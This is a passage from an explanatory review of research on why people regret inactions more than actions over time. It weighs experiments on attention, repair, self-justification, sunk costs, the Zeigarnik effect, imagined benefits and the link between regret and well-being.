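Some people may benefit from this comfort more than others. Itzkin and colleagues measured regulatory focus, which is how much a person focuses on achieving gains (promotion) or avoiding losses (prevention). Each extra point towards promotion was associated with roughly two points less expected regret over failed actions on the 100-point scale, but there was no consistent relation with regret over inactions. They also tried to create the two outlooks with a word-completion task, but it had no detectable effect on how participants described themselves, so the evidence is only correlational.

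McElroy and Dowd studied students' regret over their own decisions rather than stories about other people. They had 175 American students choose between keeping one company's shares and switching to another's, and led them to believe that the results would count towards their university's score. Everyone then learned that the option they had rejected would have paid more. McElroy and Dowd report no general action effect. Students who scored high on a trait called action orientation regretted keeping their shares more than switching, and the other students felt strong regret either way. The same pattern appeared when 121 students thought about a disappointing evening spent either at home or out.

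McElroy and Dowd argue that inaction is out of character for action-oriented people and so feels worse to them. But the part of the questionnaire they used asks how quickly people get over setbacks, such as losing something valuable or dropping a new purchase. The result may instead mean that people who recover easily can get over a failed action but not a failed inaction, which would fit the idea that people take comfort in having tried.

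All these ratings concern regret soon after the event, so they can't show that the comfort grows with time.

### Attention to the options

Kahneman and Miller also propose that people find it easier to imagine changing whatever they are paying attention to. *What You See is What You Regret* (Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether drawing attention to certain options is enough to increase regret when everybody acts.

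In a roulette game, players bet on one of 36 numbers. On some rounds, a banner listed a few numbers as "hot". After each loss, players rated from 0 to 100 how much they regretted choosing their number and how much they regretted not choosing the winning one. In a second game, players mined one of 36 blocks for emeralds, and on some rounds they first had to shortlist blocks to consider. The table gives the estimated differences in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

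| Difference in regret | Roulette, 52 people | Roulette, 98 people | Mining, 48 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some options highlighted or shortlisted, compared with none | 5.5 (−0.8 to 11.8) | 3.7 (1.4 to 5.9) | 7.0 (4.7 to 9.2) |
| Not choosing the winner, compared with choosing the loser | 15.7 (10.4 to 20.8) | 10.8 (8.1 to 13.5) | 7.5 (5.7 to 9.4) |
| Each extra option highlighted or shortlisted | −0.83 (−1.29 to −0.36) | −0.48 (−0.81 to −0.15) | −0.89 (−1.17 to −0.60) |

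Highlighting some numbers increased both kinds of regret, though the interval in the smaller roulette study includes zero. The effect weakened as the number of highlighted options grew, presumably because players had no single missed option to dwell on. In the mining game, making a shortlist raised regret over missing the winner by about six points more than it raised regret over the choice itself.

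Another possible explanation for the roulette results is that players felt they had ignored good advice. Petrova and colleagues told them that "hot" meant lucky, and the winning number turned up in the hot set much more often than it would by chance. The mining game is more convincing because players made their own shortlists, which had no effect on where the emeralds were.

The players were also mistaken about the prizes they regretted missing. Petrova and colleagues had fixed in advance how many rounds each person would win, so choosing a different number would apparently not have turned a losing round into a winning one.

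Everyone acted on every round, so the second row of the table doesn't show an inaction effect. A player who bet on 25 when 9 won could regret choosing 25 or regret not choosing 9, but these are two descriptions of one decision. The question about the missed option also named the winning number, which may have drawn attention to it. Petrova and colleagues asked both questions in the same sequence of screens, immediately after a loss, in games where a roulette bet cost one cent and an emerald was worth 25 cents. Their results show that regret depends partly on which alternative people have in mind, but not whether Peter will regret staying more than Helen regrets leaving, or for how long.

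### From equal losses to real ones

In the stories about shareholders and coaches, both characters get the same bad result. The answers are therefore good evidence that how people think about a choice can by itself create a difference between regret over action and regret over inaction, at least in the regret they expect others to feel.

It is unclear how much of the real-life pattern this explains, because real losses may not be equal. Suppose losing $1,200 by switching feels as bad as losing $1,500 by staying. If people who wrongly stay typically lose $3,000, they will still feel more regret than people who lose $1,200 by switching, because they lost more. An experiment that makes the two losses equal can't show how often this happens.

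Norms may also contain information about results. People may expect a coach to change a losing team because changing it usually helps, in which case the extra regret after doing nothing would partly reflect a real missed opportunity. The students who read about the two coaches had no way of knowing whether a change usually helps. Finding out would require records of real teams, such as clubs that dismissed their coach after a run of defeats.

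## Why regret over actions fades: repair, self-justification, sunk costs and preparation

The surveys don't show directly that regret over actions fades, because none of them followed the same regrets for years, but there are several reasons to expect it. People whose actions fail may repair the damage, persuade themselves that the result is not so bad, defend the action because of what they gave up for it, or fall back on excuses and plans they prepared beforehand. Repairing the damage improves a person's situation, whereas finding a good excuse changes only how they see the decision.

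### Repair

People who marry the wrong person can divorce, and people who join the wrong firm can change jobs again. Gilovich and Medvec call such steps ameliorative behaviour and argue that people take them more readily after a mistaken action than after a mistaken inaction. They draw on the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who saw behaviour as the product of many forces acting on a person. These forces tend to balance while someone stays put. Acting upsets the balance, which makes further change easier. Helen has already left one employer and can leave another, while Peter still has to overcome whatever kept him from leaving the first time.

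To test this, Gilovich and Medvec asked people to think of their biggest regrets of action and inaction. Sixty-five percent said they had made more significant changes to deal with the action. The 1994 article doesn't give the number of people asked. A majority of this size would be unlikely to arise by chance with 60 people, as in the first telephone survey, but it could with 30.

The figure could also be too low, because people who have completely repaired a mistake may no longer count it among their biggest regrets. But a big change is not always a successful one. A divorce, for example, changes someone's life whether or not it makes them happier.

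When repair succeeds, it reduces the real loss, so real outcomes explain this part of the fading. Suppose Helen and Peter both chose wrongly, and each is 15 points a year worse off on some scale of well-being than they would have been otherwise. Helen finds a better job after two years and has lost 30 points in all. Peter stays where he is for ten years and loses 150. Their mistakes were equally bad at first, but Peter lost five times as much, so if he has more regret at the end of the ten years, it matches his greater loss.

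But Peter could have looked for another job in any of those ten years. Much of his loss comes from not doing so, even if he regrets only declining the offer. Whether actions are easier to repair than inactions also depends on the kind of decision. Someone who fails to buy a share on Monday can often buy it on Tuesday at a similar price, while parents can't reverse the decision to have a child.

### Self-justification

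People who can't repair a bad result can still change how they think about it. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, such as "I make sensible decisions" and "I left a good job for a bad one". Helen can reduce it by deciding that the new job has its merits. Gilovich and Medvec suggest that people do this more after actions because failed actions hurt more at first, which gives people a stronger motive to ease the pain.

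Gilovich, Medvec and Chen (1995), in *Commission, Omission and Dissonance Reduction*, tested the idea with a version of the Monty Hall problem. Participants picked one of three boxes, only one of which supposedly contained a grand prize. The experimenter opened one of the other two and revealed a modest prize. Participants then either kept their first box or traded it for the other unopened box. Either way, they received a modest prize.

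In the standard game, the host knows where the grand prize is and always opens a box that doesn't contain it. The table shows what happens to a player who first picks box A.

| Grand prize is in | Host opens | Player who stays gets | Player who switches gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | B or C | Grand prize | Modest prize |
| Box B | C | Modest prize | Grand prize |
| Box C | B | Modest prize | Grand prize |

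The three rows are equally likely, so staying wins one time in three and switching wins two times in three. If the host opened a box at random and happened to reveal a modest prize, the two options would be equally good. Most people believe they are equally good in the standard game too, yet most stay. In *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018), a review of research on the problem, the share of people who stay ranges from 79% to 87% across countries.

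Players of the Monty Hall game report stronger regret after losing by switching than after losing by staying, according to Tubau, Aguilar-Lleyda and Johnson (2015) in *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)*. Switching is the better bet in a fair game, so if people regretted bad decisions rather than bad luck, losing by staying should hurt more.

Gilovich and colleagues found that, among participants who missed the grand prize and received a modest one instead, those who had switched put a higher monetary value on their prize than those who had stayed. Since both groups received modest prizes, the prizes themselves don't explain the difference. The switchers seem to have felt more regret and coped with it by placing a higher value on what they had won.

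This is good evidence for self-justification if the two groups were otherwise alike. But when people choose freely, only a small minority switch, and they may differ from everyone else in, for example, how much they enjoy small prizes. Valuing a prize more highly also doesn't necessarily mean feeling less regret. *Teaching the Monty Hall Dilemma to Explore Decision-Making, Probability, and Regret* (Bennett, 2018) cites the same experiment as showing that people who switch and lose feel more regret. Both findings can be true, because people can convince themselves that a prize is worth more and still feel worse than those who never switched.

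There seems to be no direct replication of the result about the value of the prize. The closest studies are three experiments by Geir Kirkebøen and colleagues, one of which used a variant of the Monty Hall game. Science Norway's *The cost of changing your mind* describes another, in which 109 students proposed how to divide a sum of money with a computer that accepted or rejected offers much as people do. Half of the students could revise their first proposal, and those who did regretted their final choice more than those who could have but didn't. In all three experiments, people who changed their minds reported more regret even when they did equally well or better.

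Kirkebøen rules out differences in effort and in people's general tendency to feel regret as explanations. But people who revise an offer may have had more doubts about it from the start, and those doubts could explain their regret. Either way, any self-justification did not cancel the extra regret straight after the game.

Memory may also slow this fading. Saenen and colleagues describe experiments by Petrocelli and Harris in which people played the Monty Hall game many times. Players had more "if only" thoughts after losing by switching than after losing by staying, and they later overestimated how often they had lost by switching. If people keep overestimating how often their actions failed for years, regret over those actions should fade less. But the experiments covered only a single series of games, so they don't show whether the overestimate lasts.

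### A flaw in the older evidence

Much of the older evidence for self-justification comes from free-choice experiments, in which people rate several objects, choose between two of them and then rate them all again. They tend to rate the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. Researchers took this to mean that choosing had changed people's attitudes.

Chen and Risen point out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the ratings would move apart in this way even if attitudes stayed the same, because a rating is an imprecise measure of how much someone likes a thing. If you give two posters the same score and then choose the Monet, you probably liked it slightly more all along, and your second rating is likely to show that. *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (2018) notes that the mistake of overlooking the information in a participant's choice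 affected a fairly large number of experiments over five decades. In the simplest of them, it is equivalent to misunderstanding the Monty Hall problem, where people overlook the information in the host's choice of a box.

This objection applies less to the prize experiment. Players choose a box hoping to win the grand prize, so their choice is weak evidence of how much they like the modest prize.

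### Final and reversible choices

Self-justification seems to be stronger when people can't go back. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught Harvard students to develop photographs and had each print two they found meaningful. The students then had to give one away. Some could swap the two prints during the next few days, while for others the choice was final.

After about two days, the students whose choice was final had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to the one they gave up, than the students who could still exchange theirs. Gilbert and Ebert left the only student who had made the exchange out of the analysis. A separate group of students predicted that the chance to exchange would make no difference to how they felt.

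The students knew whether the choice was final before they made it, so those with a final choice may just have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert's second experiment ruled this out. Participants ranked nine art posters and could take home a copy of their third or fourth favorite. They learned whether they could exchange it only after choosing. When they ranked the posters again 15 minutes later, the 14 people with a final choice had moved their poster up by an average of 0.7 places. The 15 people who could exchange theirs showed no reliable change.

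Chen and Risen's objection can't explain this difference, because both groups had made the same kind of choice before Gilbert and Ebert randomly decided who could reverse it. But the groups were very small, and the difference was only just statistically significant. In a further study, most people still preferred to be able to change their minds. Gilbert, however, recalls in Edge's *The Benefit of Being Able to Change My Mind* that the results led him to propose to the woman he was living with.

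Gilbert and Ebert argue that people first try to change a bad outcome, and change their view of it only when that fails. If they are right, repair and self-justification partly replace each other, and people should justify an action less when it is easy to undo. Gilbert and Ebert mention a possible example from the psychologist David Myers. Satisfaction with marriage in America had fallen every year for 25 years, even though easier divorce should have raised the average among couples who stayed married by letting the unhappiest leave. The decline may have occurred because marriage had become easier to reverse, but many other things about marriage changed in those years, so this is only suggestive.

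Everyone in the print and poster experiments made a choice, so the results don't compare acting with not acting. They also don't clearly predict that Helen will adjust better than Peter. If the other firm has filled the post, Peter's refusal is as final as Helen's acceptance, so he should grow fonder of his old job just as she does of her new one.

Self-justification also makes it harder to separate the outcome account from the experience account. The students with a final choice came to like their prints more. If Helen comes to enjoy her job in the same way, she is better off, and a measure of her well-being after five years will include that gain. To judge her decision, we would have to know how well she would have adjusted to staying. But people can also come to approve of a decision without enjoying its results more. People who let a coin toss settle a life decision, for example, judged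 their change correct before they were any happier.

### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is money, effort or pain that someone has already spent and can't get back. Suppose Helen paid $10,000 to move to another city for her new job. If she admits that the job was a mistake, she must admit that she wasted the money. She therefore has more reason to defend her decision than someone who changed jobs without moving. If this view is right, the more people have spent on an action, the less they will regret it.

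But the $10,000 is also part of what Helen lost. Someone who took the same bad job without moving lost less, and so has less to regret. The cost gives Helen both a larger loss and a stronger motive to deny it, and we can't predict from the idea of sunk costs which will affect her regret more.

Peter also has sunk costs, such as the ten years he may have spent building seniority and learning how his firm works. Helen gave up something similar when she left, which could make her regret worse. That would fit the Iranian experiments, in which participants expected more regret from people who abandoned an earlier choice. Sunk costs can also keep people from leaving, which leads to more missed chances and so to more inaction regrets, without changing how strongly anyone feels about a given mistake.

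So sunk costs could make people regret an action less or more, depending on where they spent their time and money. They also don't explain well why regret shifts from actions towards inactions over the years. Helen paid for her move once, while Peter puts more time into his old firm every year he stays. If sunk costs make people defend their choices, Peter should grow more attached to his decision each year, and his regret should fade too.

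Justifying a cost can make the real outcome worse. Helen may stay in a bad job because she doesn't want the $10,000 to have been for nothing. She would then feel less regret than someone who resigned at once, but lose more.

Other kinds of attachment can look like an effect of sunk costs. Some researchers have used sunk costs to explain why so few people switch in the Monty Hall game, but players invest almost nothing in picking a box. Having chosen the box themselves seems to matter more. Saenen and colleagues report that people were more willing to switch when a computer had picked the first box for them. In an experiment that Bennett describes, switching rose to 38% when one person picked the first box and another decided whether to keep it, although the difference disappeared over many rounds. In one study that Tubau and colleagues review, about half of the players preferred to keep their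 box even when it had been assigned to them.

A proper test would vary the cost and keep everything else the same. For example, researchers could charge everyone the same fee for a course that turns out to disappoint, then unexpectedly refund a random half of the students. If people defend what they have paid for, the students without a refund should feel less regret about enrolling than those who got one. If the fee mainly adds to the loss, they should feel more. Asking again a year later would show whether either effect lasts.

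### Preparing for failure

The last process, anticipatory coping, begins before the decision. Someone about to resign can see that the new job might go badly, so they may think through their reasons, save some money and stay on good terms with their old employer. If the job does go badly, they already have an excuse and a plan, whereas someone who let an opportunity pass without thinking about it has prepared neither.

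A plan, such as savings that help her find another job, would reduce Helen's actual loss, while a well-rehearsed excuse would change only how she feels about it. Better preparation could therefore support either the outcome account or the experience account, depending on what people prepare.

None of the experiments described here measured preparation, and the argument applies only to some inactions. Peter turned down a definite offer, so he could have gone over his reasons as carefully as Helen did and kept in touch with the other firm in case he changed his mind. If preparation is what makes regret fade, his regret should fade about as quickly as hers, and regrets over chances that people never properly considered should last longer.

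In the transfer story, Dave and Jim both agonised over the decision, so both had time to prepare. Readers still expected Dave, who stayed, to feel more regret in the long run. A difference in preparation can't easily explain that expectation, unless readers assumed that people prepare only for change.

Expecting regret may also stop people from acting, rather than prepare them for failure. Saenen and colleagues list it among the reasons players in the Monty Hall game don't switch. If so, the people who do act will often be those who already had good reasons or expected to cope well, and they might recover faster from failure even if preparing for it did nothing. To separate the effect of preparing from these differences in who acts, researchers would need to ask a random half of participants to write down their reasons and a fallback plan before they decide.

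### Do people foresee how they will adjust?

Preparation requires some idea of how a failure will feel, and people can get this wrong. In *Looking forward to looking backward*, Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004) asked subway passengers how much regret they would feel if they missed a train narrowly or by a wide margin. Passengers overestimated how much worse the narrow miss would feel. People who had actually missed a train narrowly reported no more regret than those who had missed it by more.

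Gilbert and colleagues found the same with a contest in which students ordered household products by price. Each student prepared two arrangements and entered one. Some later learned that the arrangement they had turned down would have won, and others learned that both were wrong. Students expected this difference to affect their regret, but it didn't. In this case, regret did not track the real difference between the chosen option and the forgone one.

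Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, suspected that the result depended on the consolation prize Gilbert and colleagues had offered the losers, so they ran a similar contest with a $10 prize and no consolation prize. The table gives average regret on a scale from 0 to 225, with 16 to 19 people in each group.

| | Imagined losing | Really lost |
|---|---|---|
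| The other arrangement was right | 104 | 146 |
| Both arrangements were wrong | 69 | 66 |

This time people underestimated how much they would regret rejecting the winning arrangement. Those who had really rejected it were also more careful in a card game straight afterwards. 78% of them declined to risk their winnings on an extra card, compared with 33% of those who had only imagined rejecting it.

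Fernandez-Duque and Landers left out people who doubted that the games were genuine, including 12 of the 30 who were told they had rejected the winning arrangement. Those 12 reported much less regret, averaging 95, and including them lowers the average from 146 to about 125. Leaving them out makes sense if they saw through the experiment, since people don't regret missing a prize they don't believe in. But some may have decided that the game was rigged because they had lost, in which case the analysis excluded people who had explained away their regret.

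People don't always overestimate regret in other settings either. *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* reports that people who made fairly high offers in a negotiation and unexpectedly failed felt less regret than they had predicted. Students who received better marks than they expected felt slightly more regret than they had predicted, though this result was marginal. These experiments didn't compare acting with not acting, so they can't show that people adjust better to failed actions.

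People may find it easier to get over a failure that leaves them with something to appreciate. This fits the Monty Hall experiment, where everyone who missed the grand prize still had a modest one to talk up. Gilovich and Medvec think that failed actions often leave such consolations because some good usually comes of them, such as the friends Helen makes in her new job. They expect fewer of these "silver linings" from inactions, because many inactions are accumulated failures to act. That fits Peter less well, since he made a single decision, kept his old colleagues and can value them more as the years go by.

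## Why unrealised options stay on the mind

If regret over actions fades, regret over inaction will make up a growing share of the total even if it never changes. Gilovich and Medvec think it does change, and suggest that missed opportunities come to mind more often than failed actions. As the years pass, people also become surer that they would have succeeded, find it harder to see why they held back and imagine ever greater benefits.

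### Unfinished business

In 1927 the psychologist Bluma Zeigarnik published an experiment in which 32 people worked on about 20 small tasks each. She interrupted half the tasks and let people finish the rest. Afterwards they recalled more of the interrupted tasks, a result now called the Zeigarnik effect. Kurt Lewin explained it by proposing that an intention creates a tension that lasts until the person carries it out.

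Many inaction regrets resemble unfinished tasks, since someone who never learned French or the violin can still start, whereas an insult can't be taken back. Gilovich and Medvec therefore expect inaction regrets to come to mind more often, though not to hurt more each time. That would fit the surveys, in which inaction regrets are more common but no more intense. If Peter thinks every day about the job he declined and Helen thinks about her move once a month, Peter is more likely to mention his regret to a researcher, even if both would rate the pain the same.

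Savitsky, Medvec and Gilovich tested this idea in *Remembering and Regretting* (1997) and reported that people remembered their regrettable inactions better than their regrettable actions. The theory predicts this, but regrets differ in many ways besides being finished or unfinished. For example, missed chances may be easier to remember because they concern more important things.

The Zeigarnik effect is now in doubt. Ghibellini and Meier (2025), in *Interruption, recall and resumption*, combined the results of 59 publications on interrupted tasks and found no general memory advantage for unfinished ones. Part of the problem is how Zeigarnik measured recall. She divided the number of interrupted tasks each person recalled by the number of completed tasks they recalled, then averaged these ratios. Suppose one person recalls 8 interrupted and 4 completed tasks, and another recalls 4 and 8.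 Together they recall 12 of each kind, but their ratios of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25, which falsely indicates an advantage for interrupted tasks.

| Measure | Zeigarnik (1927) | All available publications |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each person's ratio | 1.90 | 1.13 (7 publications) |
| Ratio of the average numbers recalled | 1.61 | 0.99 (38 publications) |
| Interrupted tasks as a share of all tasks recalled | 61% | 49% (14 publications) |

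Zeigarnik's participants recalled more interrupted tasks than completed ones by every measure, but on average participants in later studies did not. In the eight publications that gave enough detail to calculate a standardised effect, the effect was positive but small, at 0.15 standard deviations.

People care far more about their careers and families than about laboratory puzzles, but there is little sign that raising the stakes restores the effect. Ghibellini and Meier suspect that Zeigarnik's participants were unusually involved in their tasks, partly because professors had more authority in the 1920s. However, when experimenters presented the tasks as a test of ability, people recalled fewer interrupted tasks than completed ones, with a ratio of 0.88. In deliberately relaxed conditions, the ratio was 1.07.

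Another weakness of the analogy with regret is that Zeigarnik's participants had started the tasks they failed to finish, whereas Peter never started the other job. Ongchoco, Wong and Scholl (2026) remark in *The Spontaneous Prioritization of "Unfinishedness" in Perception* that a half-completed puzzle preoccupies us, while one we haven't begun seems of little concern. If that is right, the effect should be stronger for someone who dropped out of university than for someone who never enrolled.

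Their own experiments do support a kind of Zeigarnik effect. In each of four experiments, 30 people watched a path or a moving dot advance through a maze while coloured squares flashed along the route, then marked where the squares had been. In the first experiment, their errors averaged 58 pixels when the path stopped just short of its end point and 64 pixels when it reached it. But participants marked the positions within moments of seeing them, so the result is weak evidence about which regrets people remember decades later.

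People can also remember a failure well when nothing is left unfinished. In a 1963 experiment that Ghibellini and Meier describe, Alan Baddeley gave 28 members of the military a minute to solve each of 12 anagrams and showed them the answer if they failed. They later recalled nearly twice as many answers to anagrams they had failed as to those they had solved. *Hope of success relates to the memory for unsolved compared to solved anagrams* argues that lasting tension is unlikely to explain such results, because seeing the answer ends the attempt. If failure is what makes something memorable, Helen's bad move should be at least as memorable as Peter's refusal.

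A related finding has held up better. Maria Ovsiankina, a colleague of Zeigarnik's, found that people tend to return to interrupted tasks when they get the chance. In the 21 publications that Ghibellini and Meier combined, people did so about 67% of the time, although the methods varied too much for the exact figure to mean much. Wanting to return to a task may not require remembering it. In one study, some patients with severe amnesia resumed a puzzle they couldn't recall, though they may have done so only out of boredom.

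Unfinished things might therefore keep intruding on people's thoughts without being easier to recall in a memory test. *Ovsiankina's Great Relief*, a study of work at weekends, cites research in which people with unachieved goals found it harder to switch off from work in their free time. This effect may be a better basis for Gilovich and Medvec's idea than the Zeigarnik effect. But it fits awkwardly with their other claim, that people repair failed actions more readily than failures to act. If people are strongly drawn back to what they left undone, many who regret not learning the violin should eventually take it up, and their regret should end.

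### Confidence after the moment has passed

People often decline a chance because they fear they will fail. Gilovich and Medvec argue that these fears shrink once the chance is in the past, so that people later find it hard to understand why they didn't try.

Gilovich, Kerr and Medvec tested this in 1993 by asking people how adding a demanding course to a typical semester would affect their grades, sleep and social life. The three groups were students thinking about their current semester, students thinking about the previous semester, and alumni who had left Cornell an average of three and a half years earlier. The alumni expected the extra course to do less damage to their studies and social lives than either group of students did. Students who judged the previous semester were less worried than those who judged the current one.

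Besides being further in time from the course than students, alumni have graduated and may have jobs that make student life look easy. The students who judged the previous semester help to rule out these differences as the explanation, since they were still at university and had only just finished that semester. The experiment supports the claim about confidence, but it did not measure regret. To link the two, we have to assume that someone who feels sure they could have managed an extra course will be sorrier not to have taken one.

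The experiment also doesn't show which group was right. The alumni may have forgotten how tired they were, or the students may have exaggerated how badly they would cope. In the first case, regret would grow because memory had become less accurate. In the second, people would later realise they had been too cautious, and their regret would be closer to the truth. To tell which happened, we would need to know how students who did add a course coped.

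The same uncertainty affects Peter. If he declined the offer because he doubted he could do the work, ten more years of experience may make him confident that he could do it now, but this confidence is weak evidence that he could have done it when he got the offer.

### Forgotten reasons

Gilovich and Medvec also think people find it easier to recall what drove them to act than what held them back. Helen can say she left for a higher salary, but Peter may remember only a vague unease. Without a good reason for staying, he has more cause to blame himself.

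They base this on experiments about other topics. Daniel Read taught people a simple card game, showed them two players' hands and asked them to reverse the result by changing one hand. Most people strengthened the losing hand instead of weakening the winning one. In another study, people who read about hockey games or tugs-of-war attributed the result more to the winner's strength than to the loser's weakness. Dunning and Parpal (1989) asked some students how many more exam questions they would get right if they studied, and others how many fewer they would get right if they did not. The two questions describe the same difference, but students thought studying would help more than not studying would hurt.

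In all of these experiments, people gave more weight to causes that produce a result than to causes that prevent one, but they never had to recall their reasons for a decision of their own. Applying the findings to a career choice rather than a hand of cards requires a further assumption that, as specific memories fade, people reconstruct their reasons from general ideas about why anyone would act or hold back. This is plausible, but it should apply only when the reason for not acting was a restraint. If Peter stayed because he loved his work or because his mother was ill, he had a positive reason for staying and should recall it as easily as Helen recalls hers.

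When people forget their reasons, regret can grow even though the facts haven't changed. Suppose Peter's mother was ill and needed him nearby. Twenty years later he may judge his refusal as though he had been free to leave, and regret turning down an option that had much greater drawbacks than he now remembers.

### Imagined benefits

The harm done by a failed action is limited to what happened, but people can always think of something else that would have gone well if they had taken an opportunity they missed. Gilovich and Medvec conclude that the perceived harm of an inaction can keep growing while the perceived harm of an action levels off.

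This could make regret differ from real losses. In the earlier example, Peter's job is worth 40 and the other job would have been worth 55, so his real loss is 15. If he gradually comes to picture the other job as worth 80, he feels a loss of 40, even though neither job has changed.

Helen's regret depends on imagination too, because she has to compare her new job with how things would have gone had she stayed at her old firm. But she worked there for years and still knows people there, so she is less free to idealise it. This suggests that regret depends on how well someone knows the foregone option rather than on whether they acted. If so, a person who turns down a second year in a job they know well should find it hard to exaggerate what they missed. The harm from an action can also keep growing, as when someone borrows too much or stays in a bad marriage.

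The 1994 article includes no experiment on imagined benefits, but *The One That Got Away* (2022) provides some related evidence. Participants were more likely to feel regret when they did not learn how the option they had passed up would have turned out. The explanation is that people who choose among many uncertain options tend to overestimate the one they almost chose. The participants were mostly white and based in the United States, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research uncovers a hidden source of regret* (2022).

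People can overestimate the runner-up even when they judge every option without bias. Suppose a manager rates ten candidates who would all be worth exactly 50 to the firm, and her ratings contain random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the candidate she hires will have a rating of about 65 and the runner-up about 60. The new employee turns out to be worth 50. If the manager still believes the runner-up would have been worth 60, she feels a loss of 10 that never happened. She would not feel this loss if she had also seen the runner-up at work and learned that this candidate was worth 50 too.

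With only two candidates, the manager will instead underestimate the one she rejects, whose rating will average about 44. The explanation therefore fits people who chose one career or partner from many better than it fits Peter, who chose between two jobs. He would overrate the job he declined only if he revised his opinion of it later, as Gilovich and Medvec suggest people do.

Gilovich and Medvec accept that not every inaction regret grows. Someone who stays in a slow supermarket queue while the next one moves faster will regret it briefly and then forget it, because little was at stake. But even for important regrets, the surveys offer no good evidence that the pain of inaction increases over the years. Growing confidence, forgotten reasons and imagined benefits should all increase that pain, unless people also get used to what they missed at about the same rate.

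### Ideals and duties

Some regrets may last because of what they are about, whether or not the person acted. Psychologists distinguish the ideal self (the person someone hopes to become) from the ought self (the person they feel obliged to be). In *The Ideal Road Not Taken* (2018), Davidai and Gilovich asked people to name the biggest regret of their lives, and 76% named a failure to live up to their ideal self. They suggest that people deal quickly with failures of duty, for example by apologising, but leave unfulfilled hopes unresolved.

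Regrets about unmet ideals are often regrets about inaction. Gilovich and Medvec had already noticed that most of the inaction regrets in their interviews concerned failures of self-fulfilment, such as not getting enough education or not developing a talent. The action regrets more often involved harming someone, such as a father's regret over whipping his son. They suggested that action regrets might be more prominent and last longer in cultures that value duty to others above self-fulfilment.

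The two explanations make different predictions when someone falls short of an ideal by acting, or neglects a duty by failing to act. For example, a woman might give up music to join a bank, while a man might fail to visit his dying father. His regret should last longer if inaction makes regret last, but hers should last longer if falling short of an ideal does. Finding that most of people's biggest regrets involve the ideal self doesn't show which explanation is right, because most failures of the ideal self are also inactions.

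The number of unrealised options could also matter. A duty such as keeping a promise has a clear end point, but nobody can pursue every talent or live in every city. People may simply have more unfulfilled ideals than neglected duties, just as they may decline more chances than they take.

### Open and lost opportunities

Researchers also disagree about whether people most regret chances they still have or chances that have gone. *Past and future regret and missed opportunities* explains that Roese and Summerville (2005) combined 11 studies and found that Americans' strongest regrets concerned education, career, romance, parenting, the self and leisure. They argued that people have the most opportunity to change things in these areas. In their view, regret pushes people to put things right, so it lasts while they still can. Once the opportunity has gone, people reduce the discomfort by changing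 how they see the situation, much as the students with a final choice of photograph did.

Beike, Markman and Karadogan (2009) argued the opposite, that people most regret lost opportunities. While Peter can still apply to the other firm, he can hope to put things right, and hope eases regret. He loses that hope if the firm closes, because he cannot undo his refusal, yet the matter still does not feel settled.

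A ranking of the subjects people regret most is weak evidence for either view. Education usually offers second chances, but a 75-year-old who wanted to be a surgeon can't realistically become one. Education may also top the list because nearly everyone makes choices about it. Whether an opportunity is still open also depends on how people describe it. Peter has lost that particular offer, but he may still be able to change jobs.

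Age may explain part of the disagreement. Rutledge, Williams and Barlow (2024), in *The relationship between life regrets and well-being*, describe a German study of 122 adults in which feeling more in control of a regret went with less intense regret and fewer intrusive thoughts among younger people, but more of both among older people. A sense of control may help if people have time to use it but distress them if they don't. The study compared people of different ages at one point in time, so it doesn't show that a person's regret changes this way as they get older.

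Both views also undermine the idea that inaction regrets last because they are unfinished. Roese and Summerville's open opportunities are unfinished because people can still act on them, while Beike and colleagues' lost ones are unfinished because people lack closure about them. If either kind counts as unfinished, the idea can explain whichever regrets turn out to last.

### Do these regrets hurt?

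Missed opportunities may do little harm even if they stay on people's minds. Kahneman argued that long-term regrets over inaction are largely wistful. If he was right, a man who sometimes daydreams about the band he never joined may enjoy the daydream.

In the three joint studies of *Varieties of regret*, action regrets mainly brought hot emotions, while inaction regrets brought both wistfulness and despair. Kahneman was therefore right that some inaction regrets are wistful, and Gilovich and Medvec were right that others stay painful. The studies showed which emotions occur, but how much people suffer overall also depends on how many of their inaction regrets bring despair.

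People can also feel wistful about a choice they would make again. Peter might miss the life he could have had in another city and still think he was right to stay. If he mentions this when a researcher asks what he regrets, the researcher will record an inaction regret, even though Peter does not think his decision was a mistake. Kedia (2010) lists guilt, a hot emotion, among those that go with regretted actions, but people can also feel guilty about a choice that served them well.

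The way researchers ask about regret may also affect how much an inaction seems to hurt. Libby and Eibach, in *Looking back with regret*, note that regretted inactions tend to be painful only when people consider them in the context of their whole lives. In three experiments, people pictured their regrets either through their own eyes or as an observer would see them, and the perspective affected regret over actions and inactions differently. A survey that asks people to look back over their lives may therefore prompt the frame of mind in which missed chances hurt most, even if they could spend most days without that pain.

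### Regret and well-being

If regrets over inaction hurt, people who have them should be worse off in other ways. Rutledge and colleagues reviewed 31 articles published between 1989 and 2018 and found that people with more, stronger or more frequent life regrets consistently had lower well-being. They tended to be less satisfied with their lives, more depressed and in poorer health.

But most of the studies measured regret and well-being at the same time. Only three followed people over time and two were experiments, and Rutledge and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't show whether regret affects well-being or the other way round. In one of the studies, of 111 older adults, regret no longer predicted depression once the researcher accounted for personality.

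Some of the questions used to measure regret make it almost inevitable that people who are less content will report more of it. One study asked people what they would have done to improve their lives today. Someone who is content has less to say in reply, however good or bad their past decisions were.

The studies that followed people over time leave similar doubts. In one 11-year study, women who had changed their lives in response to a regret were less depressed, less anxious and in better health than women who had not. Making the change may have helped them, or women who were already healthier may have found it easier to change.

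The two experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, though only for a few outcomes. In one, with 176 students, thinking about regrets before bed delayed sleep only in those who often dwelt on how things might have been. In the other, a writing exercise made older people's regrets less intense and protected them against some of the sleep problems that go with strong regret. So regret can probably disturb some people's sleep, but neither experiment shows that it lowers satisfaction with life for years.

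The review is also of limited use for comparing actions with inactions, because most of the studies did not separate them. In one that did, older adults had fewer intrusive thoughts than younger adults about things they had done, but not about things they had failed to do. The two groups may have had different regrets to begin with. Still, the result fits the idea that thoughts of failed actions fade while thoughts of missed chances persist, without necessarily becoming more frequent.

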